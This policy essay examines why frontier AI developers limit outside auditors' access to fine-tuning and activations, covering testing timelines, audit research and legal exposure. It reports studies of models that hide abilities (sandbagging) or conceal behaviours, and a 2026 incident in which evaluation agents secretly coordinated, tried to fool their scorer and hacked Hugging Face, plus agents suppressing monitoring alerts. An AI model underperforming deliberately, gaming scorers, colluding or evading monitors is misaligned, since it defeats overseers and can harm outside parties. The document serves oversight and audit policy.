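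The developer's own secrecy rules create much of this work, and access to fine-tuning and activations requires the least of it, because an interface can log every instruction and limit every result without anyone watching. Conversations with staff and access to training records need much more supervision, yet OpenAI granted Apollo both in 2026, while the published terms don't mention fine-tuning. OpenAI may have judged that building the interface was harder, but if its main concern had been saving employees' time, it would probably have chosen differently.

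### How long auditors get before a release

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Auditors have usually had much less time. The table shows some of the published figures that miclchen collected with help from an AI model, and spot-checked, for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

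| Model and release date | Auditor | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
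| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In seven of the ten cases, the auditor had about eight days or fewer. GPT-5 came closest to the Code's standard. METR received the first version of the model four weeks before release, but spent only three of those weeks testing. The first four releases came before the Code, and many developers publish no figures, so the selection may not be typical. The times exclude any preparation the auditors did before they received the model.

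A few days of access can be too short to produce any result. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Fine-tuning the model or studying its activations would usually need some preparation as well. A developer that allows three days may then find that deep access adds little only because nobody had time to use it.

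Waiting four weeks to release a finished model hurts the developer, especially if a competitor is about to release its own. The model also has more time to change during a longer test, so the auditor's findings may not apply to the version customers get. Safeguards can change late too. OpenAI says it fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's protection against hacking requests before the release, but the UK institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

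Developers can reduce the delay by letting auditors start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. It argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor who had fine-tuned several earlier versions could repeat the most informative tests on the final one in a few days. Developers already give customers early access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners tried the model before its release, though presumably most of them only sent it prompts.

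Some tests are short or missing for reasons other than the release calendar. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The attack had already happened, so no product launch required the six-day limit, and letting someone query a model takes little new engineering. OpenAI may have had security reasons for the restrictions, given what the model had just done.

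In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites a Financial Times account. The institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models, so the company knew how to arrange such tests.

### Whether white-box tools find more

Some of the best evidence that deep access adds little comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a study in which several Anthropic researchers took part. The team trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to deny it when asked. Most of the analysis used versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before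 making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. White-box tools did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on harder ones they often made no difference or lowered it. A tool that adjusted the activations to make the model more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

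A developer could fairly cite these results against an auditor who wanted activations for a general search. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence the tools gave it, and experienced people might do better. The black-box tools also required more access than a normal chat window gives. The best one had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and another forced the model to begin its reply with chosen words. Customers can't always do either, so an auditor would have to ask for both. The tools didn't include fine-tuning.

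### How access compares with data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues' experiments with small auditing networks also show the extent to which extra queries or computing power can make up for less access. They tried every combination of access, data and network size 64 times in each of their three tasks.

They scored two of the tasks by AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the fairness task, they measured the error in the network's estimate.

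| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Text, a summary of token probabilities, then activations at six depths |
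| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model |
| Weights in the auditing network | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | First available hidden layer added 0.13; each later one added 0.01 or less |

For fairness, more queries reduced the error more than access did. They reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network was reasonably large, while a larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the fairness measure was a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can estimate by collecting more answers, without knowing how the model produced them.

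When the dishonest developer swapped answers, access to the hidden layers made the difference, because the developer always chose a plausible replacement. A network given only the answer could do no better than chance, however many examples it had. Each hidden layer also had to be consistent with the question, which made the deception harder to hide. Even with access, the average score was about 0.69, which is far from reliable.

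For lies, a network trained on 3,000 conversations without activations from any hidden layer scored 0.90. A network trained on only 100 conversations, but with activations from the hidden layer nearest the output, scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing activations from one late layer, at least for this kind of lie.

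The networks' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, and for one kind of lie, access to hidden layers made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to recognise the instruction to lie instead of the lying itself. An auditor looking for a new form of deception in a frontier model would face the same problem.

The study gives little support to a blanket refusal. It offers no direct evidence on fine-tuning, because every network studied a model without changing it. Goyal and colleagues left the study of access to weights and training data for future work.

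They do cite an earlier experiment in which that kind of access mattered. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors gave auditors a language model with a hidden objective. Auditors with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only use the model through an API did not. The experiment is good evidence that API access is not always enough, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. If it was the data, the training records that OpenAI gave Apollo might be more useful than activations.

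### What fine-tuning reveals

The case for fine-tuning access is clearest when a model hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team fine-tuned five models from Llama 3.3 so that some did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models using prompts, transcripts and activations, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

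Without training the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. With training, they got two right, which is still worse than tossing a coin. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of every model that was hiding it. The auditors still did badly because the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

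This confusion matters less to someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is. If a model can help make a weapon after training on one example, the developer needs to know that, regardless of whether the model was hiding the ability or only lacked a hint. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for reasons of their own. Other kinds of training, including training against refusals and training on tests where the model wasn't holding back, didn't help. An auditor would therefore need good examples from the right field.

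Four people could do the 80 person-hours of work in about two and a half days, which would fit into even the three working days the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, if the software was ready and the auditors had prepared their examples. But the auditors would have less of a head start than the team in the game, which had already studied the same models for 160 hours.

Later research still treats fine-tuning as the standard for comparison. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach to recovering hidden abilities. A white-box method may now substitute for it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed one component of a model's activations to match its value when the model was answering honestly.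 In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

The method could also make audits less hazardous. Le and colleagues worked out the change from school science questions, and applying it then brought out dangerous knowledge that the model had been withholding, so an auditor might not need to train the model on anything dangerous. But the right change depended on how the model had learned to hide its abilities, and auditors of a real model might not know that. A developer that found fine-tuning too much trouble could offer this kind of access to activations instead, but it couldn't cite the result to defend black-box access.

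Developers sometimes say that evaluators can bring out a model's abilities by other means. OpenAI's advice to evaluators recommends better tools, larger token budgets and reasoning traces, and doesn't mention fine-tuning. These methods are less useful when a model isn't trying to do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform deliberately without being caught. The card concludes that auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought" are important. If reasoning traces become less revealing, the benefit of access to activations and fine-tuning should grow, and studies of older models will understate it.

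### Whether secure tools would make audits cheaper

Privacy-preserving infrastructure doesn't remove the practical objection and at first strengthens it, because someone has to adapt the developer's software to a trusted execution environment, check the program and fix it when it fails. Computation is also slower. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that such environments still required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

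The work could save time overall if the system is used for many audits. Suppose it takes 100 engineer-weeks to build and reduces the staff time for each audit from six weeks to two. The developer breaks even after 25 audits. At five audits a year, that takes five years, and the developer will have changed its models and chips by then. If four developers split the work of building one system equally, each would break even after seven audits. They could share the auditor's side of the system, the format for requests and results, and the rules for approving a program, but not everything, because each has its own code for running models, as Google found in its pilot. An auditor could then prepare one fine-tuning test and run it at several companies.

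None of this would show how much deep access adds, because a classifier that misses a new kind of lie will also miss it inside a trusted execution environment. Developers are in the best position to find out. The method Goyal and colleagues used requires a researcher who can see every level of a model and already knows the right answers, and a developer's own staff meet both conditions. A company that thinks giving auditors fine-tuning and activation access isn't worth the trouble could run the comparison on one of its own models and publish the results.

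## Unfavourable findings and control over publication

A developer may also refuse an auditor because it fears what the auditor would find. No developer appears to have said so publicly, and few would. Casper and colleagues suspected this motive in 2024 but had no testimony from inside a company. More evidence has since emerged, including leaked accounts of negotiations over publication and an admission by outside investigators that they had worried about putting developers off. Most of this evidence concerns what auditors may publish, so it is still an inference that the same fear makes developers withhold access to fine-tuning and activations. The inference is reasonable, since such access can reveal problems that prompting misses.

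### What a bad finding can cost

A bad finding can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 because it considered the model unreliable and found that the model often ignored instructions, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It launched GPT-6.1 Sol instead at a fifth of Astra's price, which brings in 80% less revenue for the same amount of text, although Sol presumably costs less to run. OpenAI made this decision itself, but an auditor's finding could have the same effect and give the developer less control over the timing.

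Developers' safety policies also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stricter protections for models that cross them. The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, which helped the company decide to release the weights. If a more thorough auditor had fine-tuned the model past that threshold, OpenAI would have needed protections that people who downloaded the weights couldn't remove, and nobody knows how to build those reliably. A developer whose model is just below a threshold therefore has a reason to avoid the best available test.

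Bad findings could also hurt a company's value. Reuters reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in potentially major stock market listings. If a damning report reduced a $1 trillion valuation by 1%, the owners would lose $10 billion on paper. Keeping the report private might not help, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to disclose material risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves one out.

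The last drawback is a written record that the company knew about a danger. Years may pass before anyone uses the record, but it can then cost the company a lot of money.

### California's suit and what a company knew

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, the legal term for a harm to a whole community. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment.

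An auditor's report could be strong evidence for claims like these. If the company's files described the danger before the harm occurred, its lawyers can hardly argue that nobody foresaw it. Earlier suits have used warnings from OpenAI's own staff in this way. MLex (2025) quotes a press release about seven suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o "despite internal warnings" that it was sycophantic and manipulative. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida's complaint cites an admission by the company's preparedness team that safety testing of the same model had been "squeezed". A warning from an outside auditor would probably be more persuasive, since the company couldn't dismiss it as one employee's opinion.

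Judging by press accounts of the complaint, California's case relies mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and audit material doesn't seem to be central to it. The company told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited two OpenAI publications from that autumn, one reporting that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and the other finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also noted that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which matches the estimate in METR and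 Redwood's investigation. But OpenAI published its own account on the same day, so the figure need not have come from the outside investigators.

The suit shows that staying silent also carries legal risk. Bonta alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", and the state accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies this. In its defence, the company pointed to the "detailed technical and independent reports" it had published. An audit can therefore help either side, by showing that the company knew of a danger or that it took care to look for one.

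The penalties alone wouldn't be a serious threat to OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, that would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every person OpenAI had misled. The state also wants the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its business practices. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

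### Whether a court can demand an audit report

In American civil cases, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A confidentiality agreement between a developer and an auditor doesn't normally prevent this, although the judge may order the parties to keep the documents confidential. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who worked on Goyal and colleagues' study of auditors' access, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Myrow added that this depends on the parties not settling first.

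A state can also demand documents before it sues, so controlling what an auditor publishes gives a developer little protection against a determined government. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about six weeks before suing the company, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Another 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

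Companies can sometimes keep a report out of court if their lawyers commissioned it to prepare for litigation. In 2017, a federal court in California let the credit-reporting company Experian withhold the security firm Mandiant's report on a data breach, because Experian's outside lawyers had commissioned it to help them defend the company. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on a different breach, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even if nobody had sued.

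A routine audit before a model's release looks more like the Capital One case. The developer has ordinary business reasons to want the audit and may want to advertise it, so it would struggle to claim that the result is confidential legal work. It could give its lawyers control of the whole audit and keep the result secret, but then the audit would do little to reassure the public. Probably the best legal argument for refusing an audit is that refusal is the surest way to avoid a damaging report. The developer has to weigh this against the risk that a court would consider the refusal itself careless.

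### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case of a developer letting outsiders investigate something embarrassing is METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms on which they worked in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, on tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

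The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, and on what they would leave alone.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what they were for | Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern |
| The agents' prompts and instructions | Whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances |
| The sequence of key actions | How the behaviour arose in training |
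| The agents' reasoning | Whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective |
| Steps the agents took to conceal their actions | The extent of the security breach |
| Collaboration between agents | The quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Whether the ExploitGym tasks contributed | Message boards that agents had used in training since May, and break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |

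Almost all the questions in the left-hand column are about the agents. Several topics on the right are about what OpenAI did or failed to do, which is what a lawyer suing the company would most want to know. This doesn't prove that OpenAI narrowed the scope to protect itself, since the first visit was due to last only two days and six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, about ExploitGym, and it was the only one that could shift some of the responsibility away from the company. It was still a fair question, and the answer was partly yes, because the people who made ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

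### How the investigation grew

The investigators first visited from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. On that visit and the next, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. After they noted in a second draft that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts. This set came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and it partly overlapped with the first.

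The extra data changed what the investigators understood. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the agents' messages, was a stage of some large project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had helped to organise hundreds of others. With only the original two days, they would have published a worse account and might not have known how much they were missing. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back twice to look at more evidence, which a company set on hiding the scale of the attack would probably not have done.

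The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after such an incident, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test, for example, whether the model would do the same thing again with a different prompt. The investigators also had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could question nine of its researchers in some depth.

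OpenAI was generous in other ways. It raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and gave them about $400,000 worth of free model usage. They needed it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for people to read in six days. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and instances of Sol had also made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. The investigators found that Sol made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events too readily. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule this out.

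For the next investigation, METR wants outside experts to have more access, so that they can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Both kinds of access would have helped with the questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out.

### Redactions and a footnote

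OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some numbers, part of an agent's name, and some details of how the main model had been trained and used. OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason each time, which is plausible for reasoning traces because developers worry about distillation. The training details are the most serious loss, because they might have helped explain why the agents behaved as they did.

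The investigators had one good protection, which was that they could state at the top of the published version whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention. They stated that it hadn't, so readers know roughly how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material.

OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit they were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

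This admission is the best evidence that a developer's power to refuse access can affect what auditors write. It is evidence of the investigators' fears, but doesn't show that OpenAI threatened them or wanted them to be afraid. Even without a threat, an auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate sentences, and outsiders can't tell how often that happened here. METR refuses payment for its assessments, but still has this problem because it depends on developers for access. Auditors that also depend on developers for income must feel more pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask itself, "Is my business going to dry up?"

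### The negotiations over editorial control

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters, two people familiar with the private negotiations said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

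Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

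Reuters' sources said the companies were worried about trade secrets, and nobody quoted in the article claimed they were trying to hide bad results. But a contract that protects trade secrets can also keep bad results from being published. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns on the job, it includes unfavourable findings. A developer that only wants to protect secrets can list them in advance, as Anthropic did in its later agreement with METR, and let the evaluator write the rest of the report. Trade secrets don't fully explain a developer's request to approve the entire report.

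In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions, which were independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed their letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The demand for protection suggests that evaluators think they might face retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

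If a developer controls which audits are published, a clean report is less reassuring, even if every published report is honest. Suppose half of all models have a certain dangerous flaw, an audit has an 80% chance of finding the flaw when it exists, and audits never give false alarms. If a developer has to publish the result of its only audit, a clean report reduces the chance that its model has the flaw from 50% to about 17%. Now suppose the developer can commission five independent audits and publish a clean one without mentioning the rest. A flawed model would get at least one clean report 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, so a published clean report would reduce the chance of a flaw only to about 40%.

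### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Korbak's account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

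Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking secrets, which he denied doing. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang thought the message to remaining employees was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

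OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and promised to keep working with outside assessors. They did not describe the breach, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

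Outsiders can't tell who is right. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion isn't evidence of what happened. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It didn't connect the dismissals to the METR investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. If someone did pass on real secrets, fear of leaks explains the dismissals at least as well as fear of bad findings.

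The dismissals could still make audits worse, whatever the reason for them. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He has an obvious grievance, but the fear he describes is easy to understand. An employee who isn't sure what got Korbak fired may answer an auditor's questions but volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling its staff exactly what they may discuss with auditors, even if it never explains what the three researchers did.

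### Bad news that developers publish anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a lot of embarrassing material, which a developer that was simply afraid of bad findings would avoid doing. OpenAI released its own 37-page technical account of the Hugging Face attack on the day the outside investigators published theirs, and called the attack a "warning shot", according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face already knew about the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet, but the company could have said much less.

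Anthropic's July report on its models' break-ins is stronger evidence, because the company searched for the break-ins itself and could have kept them secret for longer, perhaps permanently, if the victims hadn't noticed. But it reported them soon after OpenAI's disclosure, when being found out later would have looked worse.

These examples also show why a developer that is willing to publish bad news may still prefer to report it itself than have an auditor do so. When the developer writes the report, it chooses the date, the emphasis and the explanation, and can announce the remedy at the same time. Anthropic, for example, took a month to add problems with its models' alignment to its explanation of the break-ins, and an outside investigator might have done so sooner.

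OpenAI gives up some of that control in its agreement with Apollo Research. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions, and the questions it couldn't assess. thezvi quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI is unlikely to have agreed to these terms if it meant to suppress every unfavourable finding.

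The word "simply" leaves some room for argument, because the worst finding about a model may well depend on confidential information. The main safeguard is Apollo's right to explain the effect of the redaction. If Apollo reports that OpenAI removed the main evidence for an important conclusion, readers can judge the redaction for themselves. How well this safeguard works will become clear only when Apollo has something seriously bad to report.

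### Why better tools don't remove this fear

Privacy-preserving infrastructure can stop an auditor from taking the weights, but it is designed to let the auditor take away a result. That may make a nervous developer more reluctant to grant access. When an auditor reports a bad answer from an ordinary chat window, the developer can reply that the prompt was unrealistic or that it has since fixed the model. If the lock audit's result, 130 competent answers out of 200 after fine-tuning, came with an attestation, the developer and its lawyers could still argue about what the number meant, but they couldn't easily deny it.

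Hiding the auditor's questions from the developer has a similar effect, because the developer can't predict how bad the result might be. A company that would willingly repeat a test it has already run privately may not want to take one it has never seen.

The developer and auditor can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance on the program, the questions and the form of the answer. A trusted execution environment requires some such agreement anyway. But the more precisely they agree, the less the auditor can discover. For example, a program that only counts competent lock-picking lessons won't detect that the model has also started recommending burglary. An auditor who noticed this in the transcripts would need the developer's consent to a new program to follow it up. The same thing happened at OpenAI without any cryptography. Investigators heard that agents had been improvising message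 boards for months but could look into only a few weeks of that activity.

A better compromise is to agree on the topic in advance and let the auditor choose the questions. The developer could agree to an audit of deliberate underperformance, for example, while the auditor chose the prompts, training examples and analyses, with limits only on which secrets could leave the company. They could also agree on publication before anyone knows the result. The program could send its signed result to the developer, the auditor and a regulator at the same time, with a fixed delay of perhaps 30 days before publication so that the developer could fix urgent problems. Nobody could bury the result quietly under these terms, but they wouldn't get a company that fears the findings to sign up.

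### What laws can require

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive. The commenter argued that if companies wouldn't voluntarily give neutral investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets, lawmakers should consider compelling them to do so after sufficiently severe incidents. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States, and airlines can't choose what it asks or turn its investigators away.

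American law bars people from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but they can still use many of the facts its investigators collect. This lets the board write frankly about causes without its reports being used to support a claim. A similar rule for AI audits would ease developers' fear of creating a damaging written record. It wouldn't necessarily have helped OpenAI against California, which is asking for penalties and a court order. It would also be unfair to victims if it kept the underlying facts from them.

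California's existing law on frontier AI, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack or to admit investigators. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". It defines these narrowly, mainly as death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack did not qualify because it began inside an evaluation and injured nobody.

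The EU has the strongest power to demand access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it has received aren't enough, or to investigate the serious risks of the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to include fine-tuning and activations, though the Act doesn't mention either. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

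The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. METR or Apollo can't use that power unless the Commission appoints them. It applies to models on the European market, which makes it less useful for an audit before release or for a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the public may not see everything it finds.

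The EU's Code of Practice fills some of these gaps for developers that sign it. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code requires only "appropriate" access, so a signatory can argue that fine-tuning access isn't appropriate. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who publish findings about their released models, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as giving the company notice. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

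American proposals rely more on licensed auditors. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has promoted a scheme in which the government would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The idea is central to the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. OpenAI supports that part of the Act, which was still a bill that autumn, according to CNBC. In September, California's governor signed two bills, one creating a framework for these organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both.

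A licence shows that an auditor is competent, which addresses some of the developers' worries about security and professional standards, but it doesn't determine how deeply the auditor may look. If the developer still chooses its auditor and sets the scope, it can pick the most accommodating licensed auditor and limit the audit to black-box tests. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, warned CNBC that without government oversight, auditors who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". To prevent this, a law would have to give someone else the power to choose the auditor or widen the scope, and specify when fine-tuning and access to activations are required. It would also have to require that a regulator receive the full report, so that the regulator would see the findings even if the developer's objections delayed publication.

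Laws of this kind could also make a bad finding less damaging. A company that volunteers for a deep audit risks looking worse than a rival that refuses one. If every frontier developer has to take the same tests, investors and customers can compare the results, and some bad ones will look typical of the industry. The developer with the worst model would still have good reason to fear the audit, but it could no longer refuse it.

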